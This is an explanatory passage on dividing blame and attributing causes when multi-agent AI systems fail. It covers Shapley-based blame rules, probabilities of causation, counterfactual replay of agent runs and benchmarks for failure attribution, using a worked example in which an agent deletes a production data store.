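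For any group S, Δ_S is how much its members could have improved the result by switching to their best policies while everyone else carried on as before. Triantafyllou and colleagues used these quantities to test five rules: the Shapley value, the Banzhaf index, correcting one agent at a time, average participation (their own rule), and a cautious rule that assigns as much blame as possible without giving any group more than its Δ_S.

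| Property | What it requires | Rules that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Total blame never exceeds Δ | Shapley, average participation, cautious rule |
| Efficiency | Total blame equals Δ | Shapley |
| Rationality | No group gets more blame than Δ_S | Cautious rule |
| Symmetry | Equal contributors get equal blame | All except the cautious rule |
| Invariance | An agent that never makes a difference gets no blame | All five |
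| Contribution monotonicity | Blame depends only on marginal contributions, and never falls when they rise | Shapley, Banzhaf, one at a time |
| Performance monotonicity | An agent never gets more blame for a change that improves the result or leaves it the same, if the others' policies stay fixed | One at a time |

Theorem 1 in the paper extends Young's result to this setting, showing that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and contribution monotonicity.

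However, it fails rationality, as the deletion example shows. The operator could not have reduced the risk by correcting the instruction alone, but still gets a share of 0.058. The operator could fairly object that a clear instruction would not have saved the records, given what the agent and the reviewer did.

Failing performance monotonicity is more serious if the aim is to encourage better conduct. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can satisfy it together with efficiency, symmetry and invariance. Their proof uses a game in which two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2. The reward is 0 if both choose 0. The reward is 2 if both choose 2, or if one chooses 2 and the other chooses 0. Every other combination earns 0.9.

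Suppose both agents choose 0. Either could have raised the reward to 2 by choosing 2, so by symmetry each gets half of the inefficiency, a blame of 1. Suppose the first agent then switches to 1. The reward rises from 0 to 0.9 whatever the second agent chooses, so by invariance the second agent gets no blame. The first agent gets all of the remaining inefficiency, so its blame rises from 1 to 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 even though its switch improved the reward.

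Lawyers face a similar conflict. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) considers a case where one person causes an injury and another makes it worse. To give both the right incentive to be careful, the first may have to pay for the whole harm and the second for the added harm, which together come to more than the victim lost. Shares that add up to exactly the loss may therefore deter too little.

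### Average participation

Triantafyllou and colleagues designed average participation as a compromise. For each group, the rule divides Δ_S equally among the pivotal members, those who make a difference to at least one group. It then averages these shares over all 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty groups. An agent that improves the result cannot get more blame as long as the same agents remain pivotal. In the game above, the set of pivotal agents changes, so this guarantee doesn't apply, but the first agent's blame still falls from 1 to about 0.73.

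However, average participation leaves some of the inefficiency unassigned. In the deletion example, it gives the operator 0.187, the agent 0.273 and the reviewer 0.333, so about a fifth of the loss is assigned to nobody. The operator's share is more than three times its Shapley share because the rule gives each pivotal member of a group an equal share of what the group could have saved, even when one of them could have saved almost all of it alone. The rule is therefore better suited to rewarding improvement than to explaining a particular loss.

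Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the rules in two simulations. In the first, one agent moves across a 64-square grid and sometimes misjudges its hazards. A second agent, much like a reviewer, can override these moves for a small penalty. It decides when to do so by estimating how reliable the first agent is. Under average participation and under correction one at a time, the second agent got the least blame when its estimate was right. Under the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, it could have reduced its blame by relying on a wrong estimate.

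In the second simulation, four agents move through a graph with an upper and a lower level, and every agent always chooses the upper one. Triantafyllou and colleagues varied how many agents had to choose the lower level for the group to succeed. When one was enough, blaming each agent for the inefficiency that correcting it alone would remove assigned more total blame than there was inefficiency. When at least two were needed, this method assigned no blame, because no agent could have fixed the problem alone, and the Banzhaf index assigned too much. The Shapley value always assigned total blame equal to the inefficiency. Average participation never assigned too much, but it assigned much less as the task required more coordination.

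### Blame when the evidence is incomplete

All these calculations require knowing how the agents behave, which investigators can usually only estimate. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore propose another property, Blackstone consistency, which requires that no agent get more blame under uncertainty than it would if its behaviour were fully known. It is named after the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. To achieve this for the Shapley value, an investigator calculates each agent's share under every policy that fits the evidence and assigns the agent its lowest share.

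Suppose the investigator of the deletion knows only that the agent picks the production store in between 20% and 60% of runs after an ambiguous instruction. The operator's Shapley share then lies between 0.025 and 0.092, the agent's between 0.292 and 0.425, and the reviewer's between 0.550 and 0.617. A higher rate raises the operator's and reviewer's shares and lowers the agent's, so the three minimums can't all be correct. Assigning each party its minimum would leave 0.133 of the loss unassigned.

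In the simulations, using a single best estimate typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. Choosing the joint policy that made the group look best kept the total blame from being too high, but could still give one agent too much. The Blackstone-consistent version never overstated anyone's blame, but it assigned less as uncertainty grew, which Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge could encourage bad behaviour. Average participation stayed closest to its fully informed result, while correcting agents one at a time assigned no blame even when the errors were small.

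### The cost of the calculation

The number of possible groups doubles with every added party. Four parties can form 16 groups, counting the empty one, and 20 can form more than a million. In the four-agent simulation, a laptop took about two seconds to calculate Shapley values when the policies were known, and about 92 seconds to calculate the Blackstone-consistent version.

With many parties, investigators usually sample orders at random and average each party's marginal contributions. If each contribution lies between 0 and 1, the standard error with 1,000 orders is at most about 0.016, and halving it takes four times as many orders. *Causal Agent Replay* uses this sampling method for the steps of an agent's run, pairing each random order with its reverse.

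When the parties are language models, the investigator also has to estimate each v(S) by running the agents repeatedly, and errors in those estimates add to the error from sampling orders. Sampling more orders can't correct a poor choice of reference conduct.

### Influence and fault

A party's share of influence over an outcome can differ from its share of fault. Triantafyllou and colleagues illustrate this with two drivers who collide at a junction. One ran a stop sign and could have done nothing else to avoid the crash. The other obeyed the law but would probably have avoided the crash by breaking the speed limit. A rule based only on outcomes gives more blame to the driver who obeyed the law. Triantafyllou and colleagues accept this as a limit of their approach and recommend using it alongside rules about each party's obligations.

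Qi, Schölkopf and Jin raise the related concern that a party that does more of the work may get more of the blame. The reviewer's 0.583 in the deletion example has a similar weakness, because it would be the same whether the reviewer was lazy or the screen didn't show which store the request named.

One response, in Friedenberg and Halpern's *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), is to include beliefs and costs in the calculation. They describe 100 fishermen who will wipe out the fish in a lake if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects the others to overfish, so each is almost blameless individually, although the group is plainly to blame. They first measure how much a group could have reduced the probability of the outcome by coordinating, and discount this if coordination would have been costly. They then use the Shapley value to divide the whole group's blame among its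 members.

In another of their examples, a committee of seven rejects a bill that everyone agrees should pass. A member who voted no has a blameworthiness of 0.073 if changing sides would have cost that member 2,000 units, and 0.120 if it would have cost 500. By the same reasoning, the reviewer's share should be smaller if a careful check would have taken an hour than if it would have taken ten seconds. Friedenberg and Halpern note that their measure does not account for how far a party departed from legal norms.

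The philosopher Cooper, whom they cite, denies that blame can always be divided. He compares collective responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination, so no ingredient has its own measurable part. The deletion example supports this to some extent. The largest piece of the loss, 0.95, arises only when the agent's choice and the reviewer's approval combine. The facts don't determine how much of it to assign to each, and the equal split comes from the symmetry axiom. Ferey and Dehez quote a later warning from Young that this axiom isn't plausible when the parties differ in some other important respect.

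Courts can take such differences into account by splitting the pieces unequally, which produces a weighted Shapley value. Ferey and Dehez find this pattern in *Webb v Barclays Bank*, an English case from 2001. An employee with a leg weakened by polio fell on the bank's badly maintained forecourt, and a hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The court put the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the further harm from the amputation at £112,008. The bank bore all of the first amount and 25% of the second. The court assigned the other 75% to the hospital because it was much more at fault for the amputation. In total, the bank owed £81,947 and the hospital £84,006. With equal weights, the bank would have owed £109,949 and the hospital £56,004.

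The Shapley formula can't supply the weights, so they have to come from a judgement about fault. They can have unexpected effects. Suppose an investigator decides that an AI agent can't be at fault and sets its weight in the deletion example to zero, while the operator and reviewer keep equal weights. Every piece of the loss that involves the agent also involves the reviewer, so the agent's share moves to the reviewer. The operator's share falls to zero, and the reviewer bears the entire loss. If the investigator also counts the toolmaker, with the same weight as the reviewer, the toolmaker and reviewer bear half each.

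## Causes when the agent might have acted differently by chance

Calculating the Shapley shares in the deletion example requires knowing how often the agent picks the production store, which is in 40% of runs after an ambiguous instruction and 5% after a clear one. In a real incident, an investigator has to estimate these rates by rerunning the agent. The estimates are useful only if the new runs differ from the original in just the ways the investigator intends.

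### Where the variation comes from

The best-known source of chance in an agent's behavior is sampling. The software picks each token, a word or word fragment, with a pseudo-random number generator. The generator turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026) that a model run with the same text, settings, seed and arithmetic produces the same output every time.

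The arithmetic is harder to control than the seed. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Servers process requests from many customers in batches, and batch size affects the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab, a company quoted on Simon Willison's blog, considers varying server load the main reason hosted models give different answers to identical requests.

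Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured this effect in a small model that always took the most probable token. Making the same 32,640 token choices in batches of 32 instead of alone changed 62 of them, or 0.19%. In all 62, the model had scored its two leading tokens almost equally. Repeating the choices alone changed nothing. A long answer contains many choices, however, and 53.8% of answers to a set of school maths problems differed somewhere between the two conditions. Engineers can remove the effect, but doing so slows the model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%.

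Tools can change too, even between a request and its execution. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, tested two versions of the software that lets agents create code repositories on GitHub. If a request doesn't specify who may see the repository, version 1.3 makes it public and version 1.4 makes it private. An agent using version 1.4 could therefore omit this setting, expecting a private repository, and a reviewer could approve the request. If an engineer restored version 1.3 before the request ran, the repository would be public.

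Providers also update models without announcing it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test that checked 189 access points to hosted models every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at seven providers. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model in a company's compliance documents may not be the one its customers use. An investigator who re-runs an incident months later may likewise be testing a different model.

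*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much agents vary between runs of the same task. Six models attempted 19 tasks ten times each, using simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same call. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequences of tools scored 0.87 and the details passed to those tools scored 0.69. For ambiguous requests, the score for details was only 0.52. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time.

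Yagubyan found no significant link between varying details and failure, because many of the differences were harmless, such as whether a name was capitalized. This finding doesn't apply to the deletion example, where the agent calls the same tool either way but the name of the store varies.

Disagreement between runs can also be a warning before an agent acts. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) reports 8,000 runs on questions that required searching for information. Agents were right 82–87% of the time on questions where ten runs followed at most two different paths, and 41–65% where they followed four or more. Suppose the deployer in the deletion example had let the agent act only if three independent runs picked the same store. After an ambiguous instruction, all three would pick the production store in 6.4% of cases (0.4³). In 72%, they would disagree and the agent would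 have to ask.

### Two questions about the same loss

An investigator may want to know whether a clear instruction would have prevented this particular loss, or how often the loss would occur with a clear instruction. Re-running the agent (called resampling when the same model chooses again from the same state) answers only the second question.

Suppose the reviewer approves whatever the agent requests. The chance of loss then depends on what the investigator changes and what stays fixed:

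| What changes | Chance of loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| The agent chooses again after the same instruction | 0.40 |
| The instruction becomes clear, but the agent's choice stays the same | 1 |
| The instruction becomes clear and the agent chooses again | 0.05 |

The third row shows an easy mistake to make when replaying a log. If an investigator rewrites the instruction but replays the agent's recorded command, the records are always lost, so the wording appears irrelevant. The agent has to be free to respond to the new wording.

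Trying again with the original wording would already have reduced the chance of loss from 1 to 0.40. The clear instruction reduces it by only a further 0.35, to 0.05, so crediting it with the whole fall is the opposite mistake.

These figures are also reliable only if they come from enough runs. If 40 of 100 new runs pick the production store, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. If the investigator's budget covers only five runs, the estimate is very unreliable.

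### Bounds on the single case

The probability that a clear instruction would have prevented this particular loss is a probability of necessity. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines this as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a suspected cause, given that both occurred.

To see what the rates imply, imagine we could see what each of 1,000 runs, with its own random draws, would do under either instruction. The ambiguous instruction leads to a loss in 400 runs and the clear instruction in 50. At one extreme, those 50 are all among the 400. The clear instruction would then have prevented the other 350 losses, so the probability of necessity is 350/400 = 0.875. At the other extreme, the 50 are all among the 600 runs with no loss under the ambiguous instruction. The clear instruction would then have prevented all 400 losses, so the probability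 is 1.

If p is the chance of loss with the ambiguous instruction and q the chance with the clear one, the general formula is

max(0, p − q) / p ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p, 1 − q) / p

With p = 0.40 and q = 0.05, the lower bound is (0.40 − 0.05)/0.40 = 0.875 and the upper bound is 0.40/0.40 = 1. More runs would make the estimates of the two rates more precise but wouldn't close the gap between the bounds, because each run uses only one of the instructions.

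The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer approves every request. If the reviewer also responds to the wording, the example's rates give a 0.36 chance of loss with the ambiguous instruction and a 0.02 chance with the clear one. The lower bound rises to 0.34/0.36, or about 0.944, because a clear instruction would have improved both the agent's choice and the review.

The formula also assumes that the wording isn't linked to any hidden factor that affects the outcome. For example, operators might write vague instructions mainly when the stores are badly organised, and the disorganisation might be what misleads the agent. Comparing past tasks would then exaggerate the effect of the wording. An investigator can avoid this by running the agent with both instructions on the same stores.

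In the deletion example, the bounds are narrow enough to conclude that the ambiguous instruction was very probably necessary for the loss. But if a clear instruction had still led to a loss in 30% of runs, the probability of necessity could be anywhere from 0.25 to 1, and a court that asks whether something was more likely than not a cause could not decide from the rates. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a cause to more than double the risk. More than doubling the risk puts the lower bound above one half, but a smaller increase doesn't show that the probability is below one half.

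Extra knowledge can narrow the range. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses partial information about which variables affect which. An investigator can also assume monotonicity, which here means that a clear instruction never causes a loss in a run that would have gone well with the ambiguous one. The 50 losses must then all be among the 400, so the probability is exactly 0.875. No experiment can test this assumption directly, and it could be false even though it sounds reasonable. For example, a language model might sometimes pick the production store because a clear instruction named it as the one to leave alone.

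### How the random draws are linked

A definite answer requires an assumption about how the random draws behind the actual choice would have worked under the other instruction. Statisticians call this a coupling. Suppose the software draws a number u between 0 and 1, and after the ambiguous instruction the agent picks the production store if u is below 0.40. Several rules for the clear instruction would produce the same 5% rate:

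| Rule for the clear instruction | Probability that it would have prevented the loss |
|---|---|
| Pick the production store if the same u is below 0.05 | 0.875 |
| Draw a new number and pick the production store if it is below 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Pick the production store if the same u is above 0.95 | 1 |

No set of success rates can show which rule is right.

A popular choice is the Gumbel-max model. For each option, the software draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and adds it to the logarithm of the option's probability. It then picks the option with the highest total, which selects each option with exactly its original probability. An investigator can ask what would have happened under a different instruction by changing the probabilities but keeping the same random numbers.

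In the deletion example, the agent picks the production store after the ambiguous instruction if that store's g exceeds the test store's by more than log(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. After the clear instruction, the difference must be more than log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. Any difference above 2.94 is also above 0.41, so every run that fails with the clear instruction also fails with the ambiguous one. Under the model, the probability that the clear instruction would have prevented a failure that followed the ambiguous one is therefore 1 − 0.05/0.40 = 0.875.

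Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, justify this coupling by a property they call counterfactual stability: the agent could have chosen a different option only if the change made that option more likely relative to the one it actually chose. They prove that, with two options, stability implies monotonicity, which is why both assumptions give 0.875. But they acknowledge that data can't distinguish the Gumbel-max model from others that produce the same rates.

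The method also works on text. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) reuses the random values behind each token to generate what a model would have written if earlier text had been different. If nobody saved those values, the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers values that could have produced the original text. A deployer could apply either method to an agent's trajectory if it had access to the model's token probabilities.

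Rerunning the software with the same seed and a clear instruction would produce a definite result, but that result depends on details of the software. Oberst and Sontag show that listing the options in a different order can change such a result while leaving every rate the same. A longer or shorter text before the choice would also use up a different quantity of random numbers, so a different draw would decide the choice. An operator's responsibility shouldn't depend on such details, so the bounds are more informative for assigning blame than a single answer from a seed.

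Errors in a causal model also carry over to the counterfactuals computed from it. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis and used the data to train an automated treatment policy. According to their causal model, about 10% of the patients died but would most likely have survived under that policy. In fact, the policy was worse than the simulated doctors. The model lacked data on blood sugar and diabetes, so it treated stopping treatment as safe for patients whose blood sugar was dangerously low.

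### Causal Agent Replay

*Causal Agent Replay*, a method and open-source tool from June 2026, applies these ideas to whole trajectories. An investigator chooses a step, keeps everything before it, makes one change and lets the agent continue from there many times. The tool then compares the share of bad outcomes with the original run and reports a confidence interval. It offers five kinds of change:

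- let the same model choose again;
- force a particular action;
- replace the result that a tool returned;
- edit the history that the agent reads;
- switch to another model from that step onwards.

The basic test is rerunning the model from the step in question, because this changes only the random draw. However, each rerun also generates every later step anew, so a harmless early step can look like a cause.

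Suppose the agent in the deletion example first lists the available tools, then picks the production store, and finally writes a summary. If an investigator resamples the listing step, the chance of loss falls to 0.40, but only because the agent then picks a store again. Resampling the choice of store also lowers the chance to 0.40, while resampling the summary has no effect because the records have already been deleted.

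*Causal Agent Replay* handles this with a point-of-commitment rule, which selects the last step whose estimated effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Choosing again at a later step no longer prevents the failure. In this case, the rule correctly selects the choice of store.

The rule works less well when a later step has a small chance of preventing the harm. Suppose the reviewer is another AI agent, which approves 90% of wrong requests that follow an ambiguous instruction. Resampling its approval would save the records in one run out of ten. If the records are saved in two of 20 runs, a standard bootstrap interval (which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing from the results) includes zero, and the rule selects the first agent's choice. If they are saved in five of 50 runs, the interval excludes zero and the rule selects the reviewer. The verdict changes only because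 the investigator collected more data. Reporting the size of every step's effect is therefore better than reporting just the selected step.

*Causal Agent Replay* can estimate Shapley values when two steps cause a failure only together. It was tested on an artificial three-step process whose outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. It assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to these steps and about 0 to the third. The total was 0.909, and the exact value is 0.91. That exact value implies that each faulty step goes wrong again in 30% of new attempts, so resampling both leaves a risk of 0.3² = 0.09. Resampling one step at a time would suggest an effect of 0.91 for the earlier step, because the later one is then resampled too, and 0.70 for the later step. These effects add up to 1.61, which is more than the original risk of 1.

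Such tests show that the calculations work when the true cause is known, but the published validation uses only artificial processes. The demonstrations also replace real tools with simulated ones, since an agent re-run with access to a real production store could delete it again. If a language model judges the outcomes, its errors add to the uncertainty. Because later steps are sampled again in each run, the measured effect of a step includes everything that might follow from it. Isolating its direct effect would require linking the random draws across runs, which is hard once their texts diverge.

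### Testing a repair

Resampling measures how much a step mattered but doesn't identify what should have happened instead. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, start from a proposed explanation of a failure and test it by making a repair. Their method has four stages:

1. A language model divides the failed run into separate attempts, each of which starts with a new plan.
2. For each attempt, the model proposes a faulty step and a reason.
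3. It turns this hypothesis into an edit to the plan or to a message between agents.
4. The system restores a saved state from just before the step, applies the edit and continues. It does this three times to allow for chance.

A hypothesis counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. If not, but at least two runs follow the edit, the hypothesis is partly validated when those runs make clear progress and refuted when they don't. All other cases are inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the edit. Ma and colleagues tested the method on failed web searches, general assistant questions and maths problems:

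| Tasks | Edited attempts | New runs that succeeded | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web searches (AssistantBench) | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| Assistant questions (GAIA, all levels) | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Assistant questions (GAIA, easiest level) | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| Maths problems (GSMPlus) | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

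On the GAIA questions from all levels, asking the system to criticise and revise its final answer corrected none of the 26 failed cases. Intervening at the suspected step evidently helped more.

Running the edit also exposed wrong explanations. In one case, a browsing agent had already opened the data file it was thought to have missed, and telling it to open the file again changed nothing. In another, the edit told the agent to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no tool for doing so. After Ma and colleagues added that tool and improved the handling of PDF files, the method solved three previously inconclusive cases.

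However, a successful repair is weaker evidence than it appears, because a failed run may succeed on a second attempt without any edit. The agent in the deletion example picks the right store 60% of the time after an ambiguous instruction. If an edit counts as validated when at least two of three new runs succeed, a useless edit would be validated with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648. An investigator should therefore compare the edited runs with unedited runs from the same saved state.

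A successful repair does not show that the edited step was the only cause. Ma and colleagues found that several edits could each rescue the same task. Any one of these edits may be enough for an engineer, but dividing blame would require a further rule.

### Whether the replay is faithful

All these methods depend on restoring the situation in which the agent acted. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Egor Pakhomov and Erik Nijkamp of Salesforce propose a reporting standard for claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. Their standard requires the investigator to freeze the running system mid-task, change only the part of the history that the explanation refers to, and let the same agent continue. They would also accept a method that estimates the result without running the agent, provided its accuracy had been tested against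 real interventions.

The change can take four forms. An investigator can correct an earlier error, insert a new one, replace the history with neutral text of the same length, or attribute the same words to a different source. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that changed the source, in which models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to explicitly correct a wrong claim when it was attributed to a user or a tool than when it was attributed to their own earlier reasoning.

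Removing an error from an agent's history does not reverse changes the error has already made to the world. If an agent has deleted a data store and an investigator removes the deletion from its history, the agent continues with a record that contradicts what its tools report. To measure the full effect of such an error, the investigator has to restore the system to a state from before the error.

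The proposed standard also requires a replay certificate, which is a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a reference run. The certificate needed depends on the question. Finding out what would have happened in a particular run requires a restored system that reproduces the original exactly when nothing is changed. Finding out how often an outcome occurs only requires that the restored system produce the same range of results as the original, at the same rates.

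Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether an apparently perfect copy of an environment behaves like the original. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and used a fixed program in place of a language model. Each restored copy had the same hash, a digital fingerprint computed from all the saved data, as the saved state. They gave the copies the same random seed as the original run and compared what happened next.

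| Comparison | States that differed, 5% tool failures | States that differed, 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copy with the original run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Restored copy with the original run, after restoring the random stream | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The saved data did not include the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers. Each copy restarted the sequence from the beginning, so its tools failed at different moments than in the original run. The copies agreed with one another, so an investigator who compared only the copies would have missed the problem. Saving and restoring the position removed every difference from the original run.

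Checking the final result would also have missed it, because the test program retried failed requests and received the same final grade every time. The experiment's use of a test program without a language model also limits what it shows about blame, because it can't show how often such differences would change an agent's decisions. They could matter a great deal in the deletion example, where one tool failure at the wrong moment might lead the agent to try the other store.

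Exact replay may be impossible with a hosted model. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated requests to one such model with the same seed, none of the four comparable calls reproduced the original answer. A model on a server they controlled reproduced all 34 original answers. When an incident involves a hosted model, an investigator will usually have to settle for rates and bounds.

Even those require preparation before the incident. Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* that hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services can prevent a faithful comparison when only the text of a run survives. The company in the deletion example has lost the store that the agent was looking at when it chose. Without a snapshot from before the deletion, an investigator would have to build a substitute and show that the agent behaves the same way with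 it. The reviewer can't be restored to their earlier state, so investigators have to estimate the 90% miss rate by watching reviewers handle other requests.

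## Finding the responsible step from the record

If nobody can replay an incident, investigators have only the record to work from, and reading it takes time. Experts who studied failed runs for *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) needed about half an hour for a run of 33 steps. In automated failure attribution, a language model reads the record of a failed run and names the agent and the step responsible. Developers use the answers mainly to debug their systems, and sometimes to improve the agents.

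### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) defined the task in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* and built Who&When, a set of test cases for it. The model has to find the decisive error in a failed run, which is the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed.

Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ(i, t) be the run that would have followed if agent i had acted correctly at step t. The responsible agent and step are the pair (i, t) with the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i, t)) = 0.

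This is the but-for test with a rule for breaking ties, and that rule can determine which step is blamed. If the reviewer in the deletion example is a second AI agent, the choice of store and the approval are both decisive errors, and the rule selects the first agent. The point-of-commitment rule in *Causal Agent Replay*, which favours later steps, would select the reviewer after enough reruns. For a developer, the earliest error is more useful for finding where the trouble began, and the latest for finding where someone could still have stopped it.

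The definition also assumes that a corrected run has only one possible outcome. A clear instruction would have saved the records in most runs but not all, so the definition doesn't settle whether the ambiguous instruction was a decisive error. This question doesn't come up in Who&When, because only an agent's step can be labeled the decisive error there.

### Three ways to read a log

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each of which supplied one short run, averaging nine steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a team of agents that engineers designed by hand, and average 29 steps. Human experts agreed on the decisive error in each run. Zhang and colleagues tested three procedures:

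- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads from the beginning and decides after each step whether the decisive error has just occurred. It stops at the first yes.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then divides that half again, until one step is left.

A model that reads a long log all at once can miss details. One that reads step by step must judge each step before seeing its consequences. In a binary search, one wrong decision permanently rules out the responsible step.

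In 2025, the best results were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the responsible step. Naming the agent is easier because a run has fewer agents than steps. Some results were worse than guessing. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the short logs, a random guess finds the step 19.1% of the time, while reading the whole log at once found it 13.5% of the time.

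### How the scores improved

Wang and colleagues raised the scores with a method called CHIEF, which turns the log into a graph before looking for the error. A language model divides the run into subtasks and notes what each agent observed, thought, did and received in return. It then links the steps in which one agent used another's output. The model describes what success would have looked like for each subtask, then works backwards from the end of the run and marks the subtasks, agents and steps that fell short.

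The last stage separates origins from symptoms. If a marked step received good inputs and produced a bad output, the error began there. If the inputs were already bad, the search moves to the step that supplied them. The method ignores errors that a later step corrected.

On long logs, the graph alone raised accuracy in identifying the responsible step from 5.2% to 19.0% but lowered accuracy in identifying the responsible agent from 50.0% to 37.9%. CHIEF's full method reached 29.3% for the step and 77.6% for the agent. Part of its success may not carry over to real incidents, because CHIEF looks up worked solutions to similar questions in the two collections that supplied Who&When's tasks. It excludes the question under investigation, but a company whose agent has deleted a data store may have no worked solutions to look up.

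Other researchers have used repeated runs or extra training. FAMAS reruns the failed task many times and compares the runs statistically. GraphTracer is a small model trained on artificial failures. By October 2026, however, simply asking a stronger model worked about as well, as Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. They tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies now have stronger ones.

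| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| FAMAS (repeated runs) | 55.6% | 23.8% | 62.1% | 41.4% |
| GraphTracer (trained model) | 76.6% | 50.0% | 74.9% | 28.6% |
| CHIEF (graph) | 76.8% | 52.0% | 77.6% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

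The last two rows come from Zheng and colleagues and the others from Wang and colleagues, who gave CHIEF, GraphTracer and FAMAS the correct answer to the task the agents had failed. Without that answer, CHIEF's accuracy at identifying the responsible step in short logs falls from 52.0% to 45.6%. FAMAS has the highest accuracy in the table at identifying the step in long logs, but it used about 432,000 tokens per log, nearly eight times as many as CHIEF.

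Small differences between these scores mean little. All the long-log results from Zheng and colleagues are multiples of 1/28, which suggests that they tested 28 logs, so one log is worth 3.6 percentage points. The same caution applies to the latest reported record, from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026). Their method adds a search for loops in which agents keep repeating an unsuccessful action. A language model then judges, without rerunning anything, which of up to four suspected errors, if corrected, would have let the run succeed. The reported scores for finding the step beat the previous best by 4.40 points on short logs and by 3.45 points on long ones, which is a difference of two logs out of 58.

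### Information that models don't use in their answers

Zheng and colleagues also investigated why small models do so badly. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a probe, a simple formula that computes a weighted sum of these numbers, to distinguish the failing step from the others. In all seven models they tested, which had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the probe found the failing step more often than any prompt did, on both short and long logs. With the largest, a Qwen model, the probe found 47.6% of the failing steps in short logs, while the best prompt found 14.3%.

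They then tried to make the model's answers reflect this information. Attention heads are components of a model that control which earlier text influences the next word. Some heads concentrated on the failing step, while others had the most influence on the step number in the answer. A technique called grafting takes a vote among the first group and adjusts the second group towards the winning step. This raised the Qwen model's accuracy on short logs to 30.2%. Grafting beat the best prompt at finding the step in all 14 combinations of model and log length, but was worse at naming the agent in three.

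Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have much of the necessary information but fail to express it. That is plausible, but the comparison favours the probe, which learned from labelled examples while the prompted models got none. It may have partly learned the habits of the experts who wrote the labels, such as where in a log they tend to place the error. Grafting also uses labelled examples to choose the attention heads. For now, the practical benefit is limited to small models, since the best probe scored lower than GPT-5.6 Terra when asked directly.

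### Labels from experts

All these scores measure agreement with a single label per log. The single label is the main problem, according to In and colleagues. For their benchmark, MP-Bench, published in March 2026, they collected 289 logs and had three experts independently examine every step. The experts marked each step they thought had led to the failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done. The work took about 346 hours.

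The experts often disagreed. Of the steps that at least one of them marked, 56.1% were marked by only one expert, 27.8% by two and 16.2% by all three. Disagreement between two experts reached about 60%. One cause is that a task can have several reasonable solutions. If an agent starts by writing code, an expert who expects it to search the web first will see a mistake, while another will consider the step acceptable.

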